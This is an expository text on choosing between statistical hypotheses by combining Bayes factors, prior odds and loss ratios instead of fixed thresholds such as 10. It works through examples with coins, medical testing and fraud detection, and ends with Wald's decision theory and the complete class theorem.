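# Choosing between hypotheses by costs, benefits and posterior model probabilities instead of Bayes factor thresholds

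## Bayes factors, posterior model probabilities and the thresholds in use

Bayesian hypothesis testing uses data to judge how credible each of several rival hypotheses is. Its central quantity is the Bayes factor, the probability of the observed data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys developed the method in a 1935 paper and his book *Theory of Probability*, first published in 1939. Alan Turing seems to have reached it independently at about the same time. The method has spread quickly in psychology in recent years. According to *On Bayes factors for hypothesis tests* (Klauer, Meyer-Grant and Kellen, 2024), most researchers who replace p-values with Bayesian testing choose Bayes factors.

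A Bayes factor is continuous, but people who run experiments usually want a decision, and many get one by comparing the Bayes factor with a fixed threshold, often 10. Statistical decision theory instead combines the probability of each hypothesis with the costs and benefits of acting on it. This takes more work, and whether it is worthwhile depends on what the threshold leaves out.

### Models, odds and probabilities

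A statistical model consists of a likelihood, which gives the probability of the data for each value of the unknown parameters, and a prior distribution, which describes belief about those values before the data come in. *The philosophy of Bayes factors and the quantification of statistical evidence* (Morey, Romeijn and Rouder, 2015) uses a coin to explain why the prior is needed. The hypothesis that a coin favours heads covers every chance of heads above one half, and each of those chances implies different probabilities for the possible results. The hypothesis gives the data a single probability only when a prior assigns weights to those chances.

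H0 and H1 below stand for models in this full sense, with H0 usually the model of "no effect". Write D for the data, θ for the parameters and π for the prior on them. The marginal likelihood of H1 is the likelihood averaged over its prior:

$$P(D \mid H_1) = \int P(D \mid \theta, H_1)\,\pi(\theta \mid H_1)\,d\theta$$

It is also the probability that a person who held the model would have given to these data before seeing them. The Bayes factor is a ratio of two such numbers,

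$$BF_{10} = \frac{P(D \mid H_1)}{P(D \mid H_0)}$$

so that a BF10 of 5 means the data were five times as probable under H1 as under H0, and a BF10 of 1/5 means the reverse. The comparison is purely relative. Both models may describe the data badly, and the less bad one will still come out ahead.

To get from here to belief one needs a starting point. The prior odds are P(H1)/P(H0), the relative plausibility of the two models before the data, and Bayes's theorem turns them into posterior odds:

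$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid D)}{P(H_0 \mid D)} = BF_{10} \times \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_0)}$$

*The JASP guidelines for conducting and reporting a Bayesian analysis* (van Doorn, van den Bergh and colleagues, 2020; JASP is a free statistics program) lists confusing the Bayes factor with the posterior odds first among common misreadings. A proponent of a theory and a sceptic may have very different prior odds. If they agree on the two models, the same data should multiply each person's odds by the same factor, so their posterior odds will still be far apart.

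With only two models in play, P(H0) = 1 − P(H1), and the posterior odds convert into a posterior model probability:

$$P(H_1 \mid D) = \frac{BF_{10}\,P(H_1)}{BF_{10}\,P(H_1) + P(H_0)}$$

For K models the same logic gives each one its share of the total:

$$P(H_j \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid H_j)\,P(H_j)}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} P(D \mid H_i)\,P(H_i)}$$

The denominator sums only over the models included in the comparison, so posterior model probabilities are relative to that set. Schad, Nicenboim and colleagues (2021), in *Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors*, point out that if the true model is not in the set, a model's posterior probability cannot be read as the probability that it is true. The Bayes factor is less affected, because it still measures which model predicted the data better.

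### A coin worked by hand

Let H0 be the model in which a coin is fair, so its chance of heads θ is exactly 1/2. Let H1 be the model in which θ is unknown and every value between 0 and 1 is equally plausible beforehand. Someone flips the coin 20 times and gets 15 heads.

Under H0, the probability of 15 heads in 20 tosses is 15,504/2²⁰, or 0.0148, where 15,504 is the number of ways to place the heads. Under H1, integrating over a uniform prior on θ makes all 21 possible counts, from 0 to 20 heads, equally probable, so the probability of 15 heads is 1/21, or 0.0476. BF10 is therefore 0.0476/0.0148, about 3.2, and the data weakly favour a biased coin.

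With 11 heads in place of 15, the probability of the data is still 1/21 under H1 but is now 0.160 under H0. BF10 falls to 0.30, which is a factor of 3.4 in favour of the fair coin. H1 includes θ = 0.55, which matches the data perfectly, but it also includes values such as θ = 0.1 and θ = 0.95, under which 11 heads would almost never happen. The marginal likelihood averages over all these values, so it is lower when a flexible model spreads its probability over many values that fit poorly. The Bayes factor can therefore depend heavily on how widely the prior spreads.

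Doing the same calculation one flip at a time shows what "predicting" means. Suppose the coin lands heads six times in a row. The fair-coin model gives each flip a probability of 1/2, so the run has probability 1/64. Under H1, the predicted probability of heads rises after each head, from 1/2 for the first flip to 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, 5/6 and 6/7. These multiply to 1/7, so BF10 = 64/7, or about 9.1. Jeffreys worked through these small samples and remarked that even the most extreme result in six trials does not reach a factor of 10. A seventh head raises BF10 to 16.

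After 15 heads in 20 tosses, and with equal prior probabilities for the two models, P(H1 | D) = 3.2/4.2 = 0.76. We can add a third model, H2, in which the coin comes from a known batch with θ exactly 0.75, and give each of the three a prior probability of one third. The probability of 15 heads under H2 is 0.202, so the posterior probabilities become 0.06 for H0, 0.18 for H1 and 0.76 for H2. BF10 is still 3.2 because H0 and H1 have not changed, but the probability of H1 has dropped from 0.76 to 0.18 because the data are more probable under H2.

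### The verbal scales, and 10 as a discovery

Jeffreys sorted Bayes factors into grades in an appendix to his book. He put the null hypothesis in the numerator, so his "one tenth" is a BF10 of 10. He set the boundaries at half-powers of ten (about 3.2, 10, about 32 and 100). He thought a factor of 3 was hardly worth mentioning in support of a new discovery. He expected a result with a factor of 10 or more to survive later investigation, and he took 100 as the limit for rejecting the null hypothesis outright.

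Later writers changed both Jeffreys's thresholds and his labels. In *Bayes Factors*, Kass and Raftery (1995) required a Bayes factor of 20 for strong evidence and 150 for very strong evidence. They also expressed the scale as twice the natural logarithm of BF10, which puts it in the same units as the likelihood ratio statistic. Michael Lee and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers rounded Jeffreys's boundaries and softened some of his labels because they thought "substantial" sounded too decisive, according to StatLect's *Jeffreys' scale*, which compares the three versions. Their wording is often attributed to Jeffreys.

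| Jeffreys | Lee and Wagenmakers | Kass and Raftery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3.2: bare mention | 1 to 3: anecdotal | 1 to 3: bare mention |
| 3.2 to 10: substantial | 3 to 10: moderate | 3 to 20: positive |
| 10 to 32: strong | 10 to 30: strong | 20 to 150: strong |
| 32 to 100: very strong | 30 to 100: very strong | over 150: very strong |
| over 100: decisive | over 100: extreme | |

A practical argument for the coarser, rounded scale is that its categories are less sensitive to the choice of priors. Raftery (1996), in *Approximate Bayes factors*, found that when an analyst varies the priors over a reasonable range, the Bayes factor rarely crosses more than one boundary on this scale but often crosses two on Jeffreys's.

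None of these authors offered the grades as a pass-or-fail test. Kass and Raftery called them a rough descriptive statement about standards of evidence and noted that the right standard depends on context. They cite the forensic statistician Ian Evett, who argued that a court should convict on forensic evidence alone only if the posterior odds of guilt are at least 1,000 to 1. Van Doorn and colleagues say that researchers should not treat the classification as an absolute rule for all-or-nothing conclusions.

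Schad and colleagues describe a common heuristic of declaring a discovery when BF10 is above 10 and rejecting it when BF10 is below 1/10, and they add that the threshold has no canonical value. The threshold also serves as a stopping rule when an experimenter commits to collecting data until the Bayes factor reaches 10 in favor of either hypothesis.

In the coin example, 15 heads in 20 flips give a BF10 of 3.2 and 16 give 10.3, so one more head moves the result from "barely worth mentioning" to "discovery". Jeffreys would probably have accepted the jump in the Bayes factor but objected to treating it as a change of category. He wrote that an error of a factor of 3 in the Bayes factor would seldom matter to what one does next, which is hard to reconcile with a sharp cut-off at 10.

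### What a cut-off leaves out

Jeffreys compiled his tables for the case in which the two hypotheses are equally probable beforehand. The Bayes factor then equals the posterior odds, so a Bayes factor of 10 means odds of ten to one. With unequal prior probabilities, the same Bayes factor gives different posterior odds. The table gives P(H1 | D) for three Bayes factors and three prior probabilities of H1.

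| Prior P(H1) | BF10 = 3 | BF10 = 10 | BF10 = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

The bottom row of the table describes a laboratory that screens a hundred compounds and expects one of them to work. If one compound returns a BF10 of 10, the chance that it works is about 9%, so announcing it as a discovery would usually be a mistake. The laboratory would need a BF10 of 990 to reach a posterior probability of 0.91, which a BF10 of 10 gives when the prior odds are even.

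*Introduction to Bayesian Model Comparison*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, has a smaller version with trick coins, some weighted towards heads and some towards tails. Six heads in ten flips give a Bayes factor of 2.95 in favour of a heads-weighted coin. If half the coins in the box are heads-weighted, the probability that this one is heads-weighted is 0.747. If only a tenth are, the probability is 0.247, so the coin is more likely to be weighted towards tails despite the six heads.

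The cut-off also ignores how harmful a mistake would be, so no single value can suit every decision. A probability of 0.91 leaves a 9% chance of being wrong. That is acceptable if a wrong claim only wastes a week on a follow-up experiment, but high if it convicts an innocent person. Schad and colleagues contrast a life-saving therapy, where wrongly rejecting the treatment may be far worse than wrongly adopting it, with basic research, where a false discovery may do more harm than a missed one that later studies can pick up.

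Anyone who defends a particular threshold is also defending a prior probability and a set of costs, usually without stating either. Physicists and statisticians argued about this in 2012, when CERN announced the Higgs boson. The data had departed by more than five standard deviations from what would be expected without the particle, and chance alone would produce a departure that large about once in two million times. The Bayesian statistician Tony O'Hagan objected that so strict a standard makes sense only if the particle was extremely improbable beforehand, or if a false announcement would be "dire in the extreme", and he thought neither was true. *Bayesianism vs. Frequentism in Statistical Inference* (Sprenger, 2013) opens with this episode. The five-standard-deviation rule is a threshold on a different statistic, but the form of O'Hagan's objection also applies to Bayes factor thresholds,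 whether or not he was right about the Higgs.

### Evidence, belief and action

Sprenger borrows from the statistician Richard Royall a distinction between three questions: how strongly the data support one hypothesis over another, what a person should believe, and what a person should do. The schools of statistics have tended to start from different questions. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson built their tests around action and its error rates, Ronald Fisher cared about evidence, and Bayesians begin with belief.

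The Bayes factor measures evidence, which Morey and colleagues define as the change that data make in the credibility of a hypothesis relative to a rival. Posterior model probabilities measure belief, and they also require prior probabilities. Suppose a coin lands heads 16 times in 20, so that BF10 is 10.3, and only one coin in a hundred is biased. The evidence for bias is strong on Jeffreys's scale, but the probability of bias is still only about 0.09. A referee with a spare coin should probably swap it, since swapping has no downside, while someone with the same evidence and belief who is thinking of accusing the coin's owner of fraud should wait.

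They lack a rule for getting from belief to action. A decision function is such a rule, and it assigns an action to every possible data set. A count of heads in 20 flips has 21 possible values, so a decision function for it is a list of 21 actions. One such list is "call the coin biased at 0 to 4 heads or at 16 to 20, and otherwise keep using it". The threshold of 10 produces this same list, so it is also a decision function, but one whose priors and losses are unstated. A person can make them explicit by stating the prior probability of each hypothesis and the loss from each action if that hypothesis is true. For each data set, the function then picks the action with the lowest posterior expected loss, which is the average of the action's losses weighted by the posterior probabilities of the hypotheses.

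## The decision rule for two hypotheses and two actions

The simplest decision problem has two hypotheses, H0 and H1, and two actions, one suited to each. Given a loss for each of the four possible outcomes, the rule for choosing an action is a threshold on the Bayes factor. Unlike the conventional threshold of 10, this one depends on the prior odds and the losses.

### From a loss table to a threshold

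*How to Guide Decisions with Bayes Factors* (Schwaferts and Augustin, 2021) uses the example of giving aspirin to prevent heart attacks. If aspirin has a negligible effect (H0) and doctors prescribe it, patients suffer side effects for little or no benefit. If it works (H1) and doctors withhold it, some patients have heart attacks that it would have prevented. L_F is the loss from the first error, a false claim, and L_M is the loss from the second, a missed claim. Correct choices are assumed to have zero loss.

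| | H0 true | H1 true |
|---|---|---|
| Act on H0 (no aspirin) | 0 | L_M |
| Act on H1 (aspirin) | L_F | 0 |

Acting on H1 costs something only if H0 is true, so its posterior expected loss is L_F times P(H0 | D). Acting on H0 costs something only if H1 is true, and its expected loss is L_M times P(H1 | D). If we take the action with the lower expected loss, a criterion that decision theory justifies separately, we should act on H1 when

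$$L_F\,P(H_0 \mid D) < L_M\,P(H_1 \mid D)$$

Dividing both sides by L_M P(H0 | D) leaves the posterior odds on one side and the cost ratio k on the other:

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid D)}{P(H_0 \mid D)} > \frac{L_F}{L_M} = k$$

Only the ratio of the losses matters, so losses of 10 and 5 dollars lead to the same decision as losses of 10 million and 5 million dollars. If the two sides are equal, either action will do.

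The same condition has two other useful forms, a cut-off on the probability of H1 and, after dividing by the prior odds, a cut-off on the Bayes factor:

$$P(H_1 \mid D) > \frac{k}{1+k} \qquad\qquad BF_{10} > \frac{k}{\text{prior odds}}$$

Suppose a false claim is four times as bad as a missed one. Then k = 4, and we should act on H1 when its probability exceeds 0.8. With even prior odds, BF10 has to exceed 4. With prior odds of 1 to 10 it has to exceed 40. (Schwaferts and Augustin put H0 on top of their Bayes factor, so the inequality runs the other way in their paper.)

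The referee and the accuser in the coin example have the same evidence and prior odds of 1 to 99, and differ only in k. If swapping a fair coin is a hundredth as bad as playing on with a biased one, then k = 0.01 and the referee needs a BF10 above 0.99. That takes at least 14 heads in 20 flips, or at most 6. If accusing an honest owner is 20 times as bad as letting a cheat go, then k = 20 and the accuser needs a BF10 above 1,980, which takes at least 19 heads or at most 1.

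Kadane and Dickey (1980), in *Bayesian Decision Theory and the Simplification of Models*, derive the same threshold, the loss ratio divided by the prior odds, but call it an "optimistic special case". The threshold holds when the loss depends only on which hypothesis is true. If missing a large effect causes a greater loss than missing a small one, the Bayes factor no longer provides all the information needed for the decision.

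### Only differences in utility count

The table above gives correct choices a loss of zero, which may look like a restriction, since a true discovery is surely worth something. It isn't one. Give each outcome a utility, with U_TC for a true claim, U_MC for a missed claim, U_FC for a false claim and U_TR for a true rejection. Claiming has the higher expected utility when

$$P(H_1 \mid D)\,U_{TC} + P(H_0 \mid D)\,U_{FC} > P(H_1 \mid D)\,U_{MC} + P(H_0 \mid D)\,U_{TR}$$

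Collecting the terms for each hypothesis gives the old rule back, with

$$k = \frac{U_{TR} - U_{FC}}{U_{TC} - U_{MC}}$$

The numerator is how much better it is to hold back than to claim if H0 is true. The denominator is how much better it is to claim than to hold back if H1 is true. Adding any constant to both utilities under H0, or to both under H1, doesn't change k. Subtracting the utility of the correct choice from each pair produces the zeros in the loss table.

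Schad and colleagues give an illustrative set of utilities for claiming a discovery.

| | H0 true | H1 true |
|---|---|---|
| Claim a discovery | −50 | 10 |
| Make no claim | 5 | −5 |

Making no claim is better by 55 points if H0 is true, and making the claim is better by 15 points if H1 is true. So k = 55/15, or 3.67, and a researcher with these utilities should make the claim when P(H1 | D) exceeds 55/70, or 0.786. Comparing only the two errors, −50 and −5, would give k = 10 and a cut-off of 0.909, and the researcher would wrongly make no claim when P(H1 | D) was between 0.786 and 0.909.

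If the coin lands heads in 15 of 20 flips and the prior odds are even, the probability of bias is 0.763, just under the cut-off. Claiming bias then has an expected utility of 0.763 × 10 − 0.237 × 50, or about −4.2, while making no claim has about −2.6, so making no claim is better. With 16 heads the probability is 0.911, and claiming bias is better, with an expected utility of 4.7 against −4.1. With the same utilities, a laboratory that expects one compound in a hundred to work needs a BF10 above 363 to claim that a compound works.

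Schad and colleagues give a second set of values, with 1 for a true claim, −0.5 for a missed claim, −1.5 for a false claim and 0.5 for a true rejection. These give k = 1.33 and a cut-off of 0.571, so 15 heads would now be enough. They say that the numbers in both sets are arbitrary. The hard part is finding defensible numbers, and the algebra doesn't show how to do that.

Sometimes the utilities are amounts of money. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, considers a bank that must approve or refuse a credit card transaction, where H1 is that the transaction is fraudulent. Refusing a fraudulent transaction is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 because the customer is annoyed. Approving a legitimate transaction earns 2% of the amount, while approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. For a $50 purchase, approving is better by $21 if the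 purchase is legitimate and refusing is better by $70 if it is fraudulent, so k = 0.3 and the bank should refuse when the probability of fraud is above 23%. For a $1,000 purchase, the two differences are $40 and $1,020, and the cut-off drops to 3.8%. The bank should therefore refuse a $1,000 purchase with a 10% chance of fraud, even though it is 90% likely to be legitimate.

Elkan also warns against measuring the entries of a table from different baselines. His example is a widely used data set on German bank loans, which assigns a cost of 5 to lending to a customer who defaults, 1 to refusing a customer who would have repaid, and 0 to correct choices. He objects that a refusal has the same effect on the bank's cash whichever kind of customer it was, so the two entries for refusal should be equal. He is right that adding up the original table, which records regrets, over many customers gives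 the wrong change in the bank's assets. But the table still leads to the correct lending decisions. If a refusal is worth 0, a repaid loan 1 and a default −5, the differences between lending and refusing are still 1 and 5, so under either table the bank should refuse when the probability of default exceeds one sixth.

The decision rule requires both differences to be positive. If claiming is at least as good as not claiming under both hypotheses, we should claim regardless of the data, and we don't need to compute a Bayes factor.

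### Acting against the evidence

When k is below 1, the rule can recommend acting on H1 even though the data favour H0. For example, giving a cheap, safe therapy for a serious disease needlessly might be one twentieth as bad as withholding it when it works. Suppose a trial gives a BF10 of 0.5, so the data are twice as probable if the therapy is useless. With even prior odds, the probability that it works is one third. If a needless treatment counts as a loss of 1 and a missed one as 20, the expected loss is 0.67 for giving the therapy and 6.67 for withholding it. Under the rule, doctors should give it unless BF10 is below 0.05, a factor of 20 in favour of no effect.

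This decision accounts for the trial data, which lowered the probability that the therapy works from 0.5 to 0.33. That probability would have to fall below 1/21, about 0.048, before the saving from stopping outweighed the risk.

*Losses and Decision Making*, a chapter of an online textbook on Bayesian statistics, gives a similar example about HIV testing. About 1.5 people in a thousand are infected, and the test detects 93% of infections but gives a false positive for 1% of uninfected people. A positive result therefore has a BF10 of 93 in favour of infection, yet the probability of infection is only about 0.12. Suppose the loss is 1,000 for missing an infection and 10 for wrongly diagnosing one. Treating the patient as uninfected then has an expected loss of 120, against 8.8 for treating the patient as infected. If the loss is 10 for both errors, the expected losses are 1.2 and 8.8, so the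 rule favours treating the patient as uninfected.

A fixed Bayes factor threshold of 10 leads to "infected" in both cases, because the Bayes factor of 93 exceeds 10. That decision is right only when missing an infection is much worse than a false alarm. With equal losses and an infection this rare, BF10 would have to exceed 675 to justify "infected".

The cost ratio may also be far above 1. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that clinicians may treat for malaria when it is not very probable, but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy. In science, *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026), a thesis on testing theories with computer simulators, starts from the view that refuting a valid theory does much more harm than failing to reject an invalid one. Someone who holds that view and takes the established theory as H0 should use a large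 k.

### Running the rule backwards

The threshold on BF10 is k divided by the prior odds, so the cost ratio k is the threshold times the prior odds. The table gives the cost ratio implied by three common thresholds.

| Prior odds of H1 | BF10 > 3 | BF10 > 10 | BF10 > 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| 1 to 3 | 1 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 1 to 10 | 0.3 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 to 100 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

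With even prior odds, Bayes factor thresholds of 3, 10 and 30 are right when a false claim is 3, 10 and 30 times as bad as a missed discovery. With prior odds of 1 to 10, a threshold of 10 is right when the two errors are equally bad. With prior odds of 1 to 100, the same threshold is right only if missing a discovery is ten times as bad as announcing a false one. Few scientists would say they believe that. Most people who adopt a threshold of 10 do so to be careful, but in a field that tests many improbable hypotheses, it is too lenient.

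In machine learning, it is common to pick whichever model has the higher posterior probability. This is optimal when the two errors are equally bad, so that k = 1 and the cut-off is 0.5. Schad and colleagues write that it is optimal when all combinations of decision and truth have equal utility, but they can't mean quite that, since no action would then be better than any other.

Choosing a threshold by its error rate also implies a cost ratio. In *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing*, Schultzberg and Frånberg (2026) study online experiments in which a company shows different users one of two versions of a product. They show that if the company claims a difference only when BF10 reaches 20, it will make a false claim in at most 5% of the cases where there is no difference, however often it checks the data. If the experiment is over and the prior odds are even, using a cut-off of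 20 also implies that a false claim is 20 times as bad as a missed difference. A manager who picked 5% out of habit may not agree with that ratio.

The costs implied by doctors' treatment thresholds can differ greatly from calculated costs. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews studies of how probable tuberculosis must be before a doctor should start treatment without further tests. Thresholds calculated from the harms of the disease and the drugs are about 2% to 3% for patients in whom a microscope test has found no bacteria. Most physicians said they would not treat below 20% to 50%. The calculated thresholds correspond to a k of 32 to 49, meaning that an untreated case is 32 to 49 times as bad as a needless treatment, whereas the physicians' thresholds correspond to a k of 1 to 4.

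The physicians may be combining the numbers badly, or the calculation may have left out something they care about. De Rooij and colleagues also report that clinicians seem to weigh a death caused by unnecessary treatment more heavily than a death from untreated disease, and that in a small survey in Rwanda the calculated cut-off rose from 2.8% to 11.9% once it included cost and regret. The size of the gap is at least a good reason to write the losses down.

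### Waiting as a third action

Often a person can also put the decision off. Suppose that waiting costs w whichever hypothesis is true. Acting on H1 still has an expected loss of L_F × (1 − P(H1 | D)), acting on H0 still has L_M × P(H1 | D), and waiting has w. So waiting beats acting on H0 when P(H1 | D) is above w/L_M, and it beats acting on H1 when P(H1 | D) is below 1 − w/L_F:

$$\frac{w}{L_M} < P(H_1 \mid D) < 1 - \frac{w}{L_F}$$

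Suppose a false claim of H1 costs 10, a missed claim costs 5 and waiting costs 1. Waiting then has the lowest expected cost when the posterior probability of H1 is between 0.2 and 0.9. With even prior odds, this corresponds to a BF10 between 0.25 and 9. Because a false claim costs more than a missed one, claiming H1 requires stronger evidence (a BF10 above 9) than deciding against it (a BF01 above 4).

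Without the option to wait, the cut-off in this example is 2/3, where the other two actions both have an expected loss of 3.33. At any other probability, one of them has a lower expected loss, so waiting is never the best choice if its loss w is more than 3.33. In general, waiting can be the best choice only if w is below L_F L_M/(L_F + L_M).

The convention of cutting the Bayes factor at 10 and 1/10, with an inconclusive verdict in between, also implies particular losses. With even prior odds, the cutoffs correspond to posterior probabilities of 10/11 and 1/11, which are the right boundaries if the two errors are equally bad and each is 11 times as bad as an inconclusive verdict. *Familial inference* (2022), a paper on tests about the centre of a distribution, explicitly sets the loss at 20 for either error and 1 for an indeterminate verdict, so its test accepts a hypothesis only when that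 hypothesis has a posterior probability above 0.95.

The cost of waiting may depend on which hypothesis is true. A delay does more harm if the therapy works, because patients go without it in the meantime. Reimann, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *Logical coherence in Bayesian simultaneous three-way hypothesis tests*, give the cut-offs for this case. If waiting costs 2 when H1 is true and 0.5 when H0 is true, and the errors still cost 5 and 10, the zone for waiting moves from 0.2–0.9 to about 0.14–0.83. Both boundaries drop, so starting requires a smaller probability of benefit, and giving up requires stronger evidence against benefit.

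A single number for w does not capture what the person does while waiting. Schultzberg and Frånberg let the third action be "collect another observation" and derive its cost from what the new data might show. The probabilities at which continuing is best still form an interval containing k/(1+k), where the other two actions tie, but its endpoints have no general formula. In medicine the third action is often a test. In one South African study that de Rooij and colleagues review, doctors considered imaginary HIV patients with possible tuberculosis. For unstable patients in hospital, the cut-off for treating was 3.4% when no test was available. With a rapid test, it made sense to test patients whose probability of tuberculosis was between 0.08% and 23%.

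### More than two models

With K models and any number of actions, the loss table becomes a matrix with a row for each action and a column for each model. The expected loss of an action a is the sum along its row, weighted by the posterior probabilities:

$$\text{expected loss}(a) = \sum_{j=1}^{K} L(a, H_j)\,P(H_j \mid D)$$

The best action is the one whose row has the smallest sum. For example, a patient's infection is viral with probability 0.5, caused by bacterium X with probability 0.3, and caused by bacterium Y with probability 0.2. The doctor can withhold antibiotics or prescribe one that cures infections with X and partly works on Y.

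| | Viral (0.5) | Bacterium X (0.3) | Bacterium Y (0.2) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No antibiotic | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Antibiotic | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1.6 |

A virus is the most probable cause, and doing nothing is the best response to a virus, but giving the antibiotic has less than a third of the expected loss of doing nothing. If the probabilities of the two bacteria stay in the same ratio, the probability of a virus has to reach about 0.81 before withholding the drug is better.

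Picking the most probable model is optimal when there is one action per model, every error costs 1 and every correct choice costs 0. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) points out that most of the machine learning literature uses this rule, although it stops being optimal when the costs are unequal or the actions do not match the classes one to one. An extension adds the option "don't know" at a cost λ between 0 and 1. The rule in *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) is to report the most probable hypothesis if its probability is at least 1 − λ, and otherwise to abstain. With λ = 0.3, the doctor would decline to name a cause, which is sensible if the question is only what the cause is, but the doctor must still decide whether to prescribe.

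Large cost matrices often contain rows for actions that nobody should choose. Elkan notes that we can remove an action if another costs no more under every model. This rule does not remove every useless action. In the earlier example, waiting at a cost of 4 is never best, but it costs less than a false claim or a missed claim, so neither of the other actions beats it under both hypotheses.

Replacing the matrix with a series of separate yes-or-no tests is also risky. Suppose a laboratory knows that exactly one of 20 compounds works and, after a first experiment, still gives each a 0.05 probability of being the one. Each compound then has a 0.95 probability of being inert. If the laboratory tests the hypothesis "this compound is inert" for each one and accepts any hypothesis with a probability above 0.9, it will accept all 20 and discard the compound that works. Reimann and colleagues prove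 that whenever the unknown quantity has three or more possible values and the losses for accepting, rejecting and staying undecided are constants, some posterior distribution will produce conflicting verdicts. They propose a more complicated loss function that removes the conflicts. A simpler solution for the laboratory is to treat "discard all 20" as one action in a matrix with 20 models. That action discards the working compound under every model, so its expected loss is the full loss from that mistake.

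## The statistical decision theory behind the rule

The previous section assumed that the best action is the one with the lowest posterior expected loss. A sceptic may object that this average depends on prior probabilities, which many scientists refuse to supply, and that someone who makes a decision only once may not care about averages. Decision theorists defend the rule with two different arguments. One starts from how often a procedure goes wrong, without referring to belief, and the other starts from what makes a person's preferences consistent.

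### Wald's framework

Abraham Wald developed the first approach between 1939 and 1950. He described a decision problem by a set of possible actions, a set of possible states of the world (here, the hypotheses), a loss L(a, H) for each pair of action and state, and a model that gives the probability of each data set in each state. A decision function δ assigns an action δ(D) to every data set D. Rougier (2017), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, notes that tests and estimates differ in this framework only in their sets of actions. In a test the action is to pick a hypothesis, and in an estimate it is to name a value.

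Wald judged a decision function by its average loss over all the data that a given state could produce. This average is the risk function:

$$R(\delta, H_j) = \sum_{D} L(\delta(D), H_j)\,P(D \mid H_j)$$

With two hypotheses and no loss for correct choices, the risk function consists of two numbers, neither of which involves a prior. If H0 is true, the risk is L_F × α, where α is the probability of a false claim. If H1 is true, it is L_M × β, where β is the probability of a missed claim.

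The HIV test from the previous section (93% detection, 1% false positives) has two possible results and the doctor has two possible actions, so there are four decision functions. The table shows their risks if each error costs 1.

| Decision function | Risk if uninfected | Risk if infected |
|---|---|---|
| Never diagnose infection | 0 | 1 |
| Diagnose after a positive result | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Always diagnose infection | 1 | 0 |
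| Diagnose after a negative result | 0.99 | 0.93 |

The last function is worse than the second in both states, so the second dominates it. In general, one function dominates another if its risk is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. A function is admissible if no other function dominates it.

Hardly anyone objects to discarding dominated functions, but this leaves too many. "Never diagnose" remains, for example, because no other function has zero false alarms. In *Statistical decision theory*, Kasy (2026) compares the problem to one in welfare economics, with states in place of people. Replacing a dominated function is like making a change that benefits someone and harms nobody. To choose among the remaining functions, a statistician has to decide how much weight to give each state, as an economist has to decide how much weight to give each person's welfare. A prior is one way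 to set the weights on states.

### Choosing separately for each data set

The Bayes risk of a decision function is its risk averaged over the prior:

$$r(\delta) = \sum_j P(H_j)\,R(\delta, H_j)$$

Now substitute the definition of R. The probability P(H_j) × P(D | H_j) is the same as P(D) × P(H_j | D), since both are the probability that H_j is true and D occurs. So

$$r(\delta) = \sum_{D} P(D)\left[\sum_j L(\delta(D), H_j)\,P(H_j \mid D)\right]$$

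The bracket is the posterior expected loss of the action that δ assigns to D. The action chosen for one data set affects only that data set's bracket, and P(D) is never negative. Choosing the action with the lowest posterior expected loss for each data set therefore minimizes the whole sum.

Rougier calls this result "astounding" because it makes a seemingly hopeless search easy. With 20 coin flips and two actions there are 2²¹ decision functions, more than two million, but finding the best one takes only 21 comparisons. The result also means that choosing the best complete plan before the experiment leads to the same action as waiting for the data and then minimising expected loss.

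The rule also implies that the best action depends on the data only through the likelihood. Leonard Savage, in the lecture that opens *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (Savage, Bartlett and colleagues, 1962), describes a biologist who finds 6 red-eyed flies among 100. The biologist may have planned to look at 100 flies or to keep looking until the sixth red-eyed one turned up. If λ is the proportion of red-eyed flies in the population, the probability of the data is proportional to λ⁶(1 − λ)⁹⁴ under either plan, so the posterior and the best action are the same. Savage saw this as a strength, but statisticians who want guaranteed error rates disagree because those rates depend on the plan.

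### The complete class theorem

So far we have assumed a prior. Wald's complete class theorem shows that people who reject priors but avoid dominated decision functions still act as if they had one. If there are finitely many states, actions and possible data sets, a decision function is admissible if and only if it minimises the Bayes risk for some prior that gives every state a positive probability.

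With two states, the proof can be drawn as a graph. Each HIV decision function is a point, with its risk for an uninfected person on the horizontal axis and its risk for an infected person on the vertical axis. A doctor could also choose between two functions by tossing a coin, possibly a biased one, which gives a point on the straight line between them. The attainable risks therefore fill a four-sided figure with the four functions at its corners. A point is admissible if no other point in the figure is at least as low and at least as far left. The admissible points form the two lower-left edges, which run from "never diagnose" at (0, 1) to "diagnose after a positive result" at (0.01, 0.07) and then to "always diagnose" at (1, 0).

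Now choose a prior. All points with the same Bayes risk c lie on the line

$$P(H_0)\,r_0 + P(H_1)\,r_1 = c$$

where r₀ and r₁ are the two risks. Its slope is −P(H0)/P(H1). Start with a line below the figure and raise c until the line touches it. The point of contact is the best decision function for that prior. A steep line, from a prior under which infection is very unlikely, touches at "never diagnose". A shallow line touches at "always diagnose". The two edges have slopes of −93 and −0.071, so following the test is best when P(H0)/P(H1) is between 0.071 and 93. As the prior varies, the line touches every point on these edges and never touches any other part of the figure.

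If the losses are unequal, the relevant ratio is k × P(H0)/P(H1), the cost ratio divided by the prior odds. This is the Bayes factor threshold from the previous section. The numbers 93 and 0.071 are the Bayes factors for a positive and a negative result, so the geometric argument, which began without priors, leads to the same rule.

The coin tosses matter to the proof because a random mixture of decision functions can dominate a function that none of them dominates alone. Suppose a rival test misses only 5% of infections but gives a false positive for half of all uninfected people, and a clinic can use only one of the two tests. The rival's risks are (0.5, 0.05), and none of the three admissible functions in the table dominates it. But if the clinic followed the first test 55% of the time and diagnosed everyone the other 45%, its risks would be about (0.46, 0.04), which are lower in both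 states.

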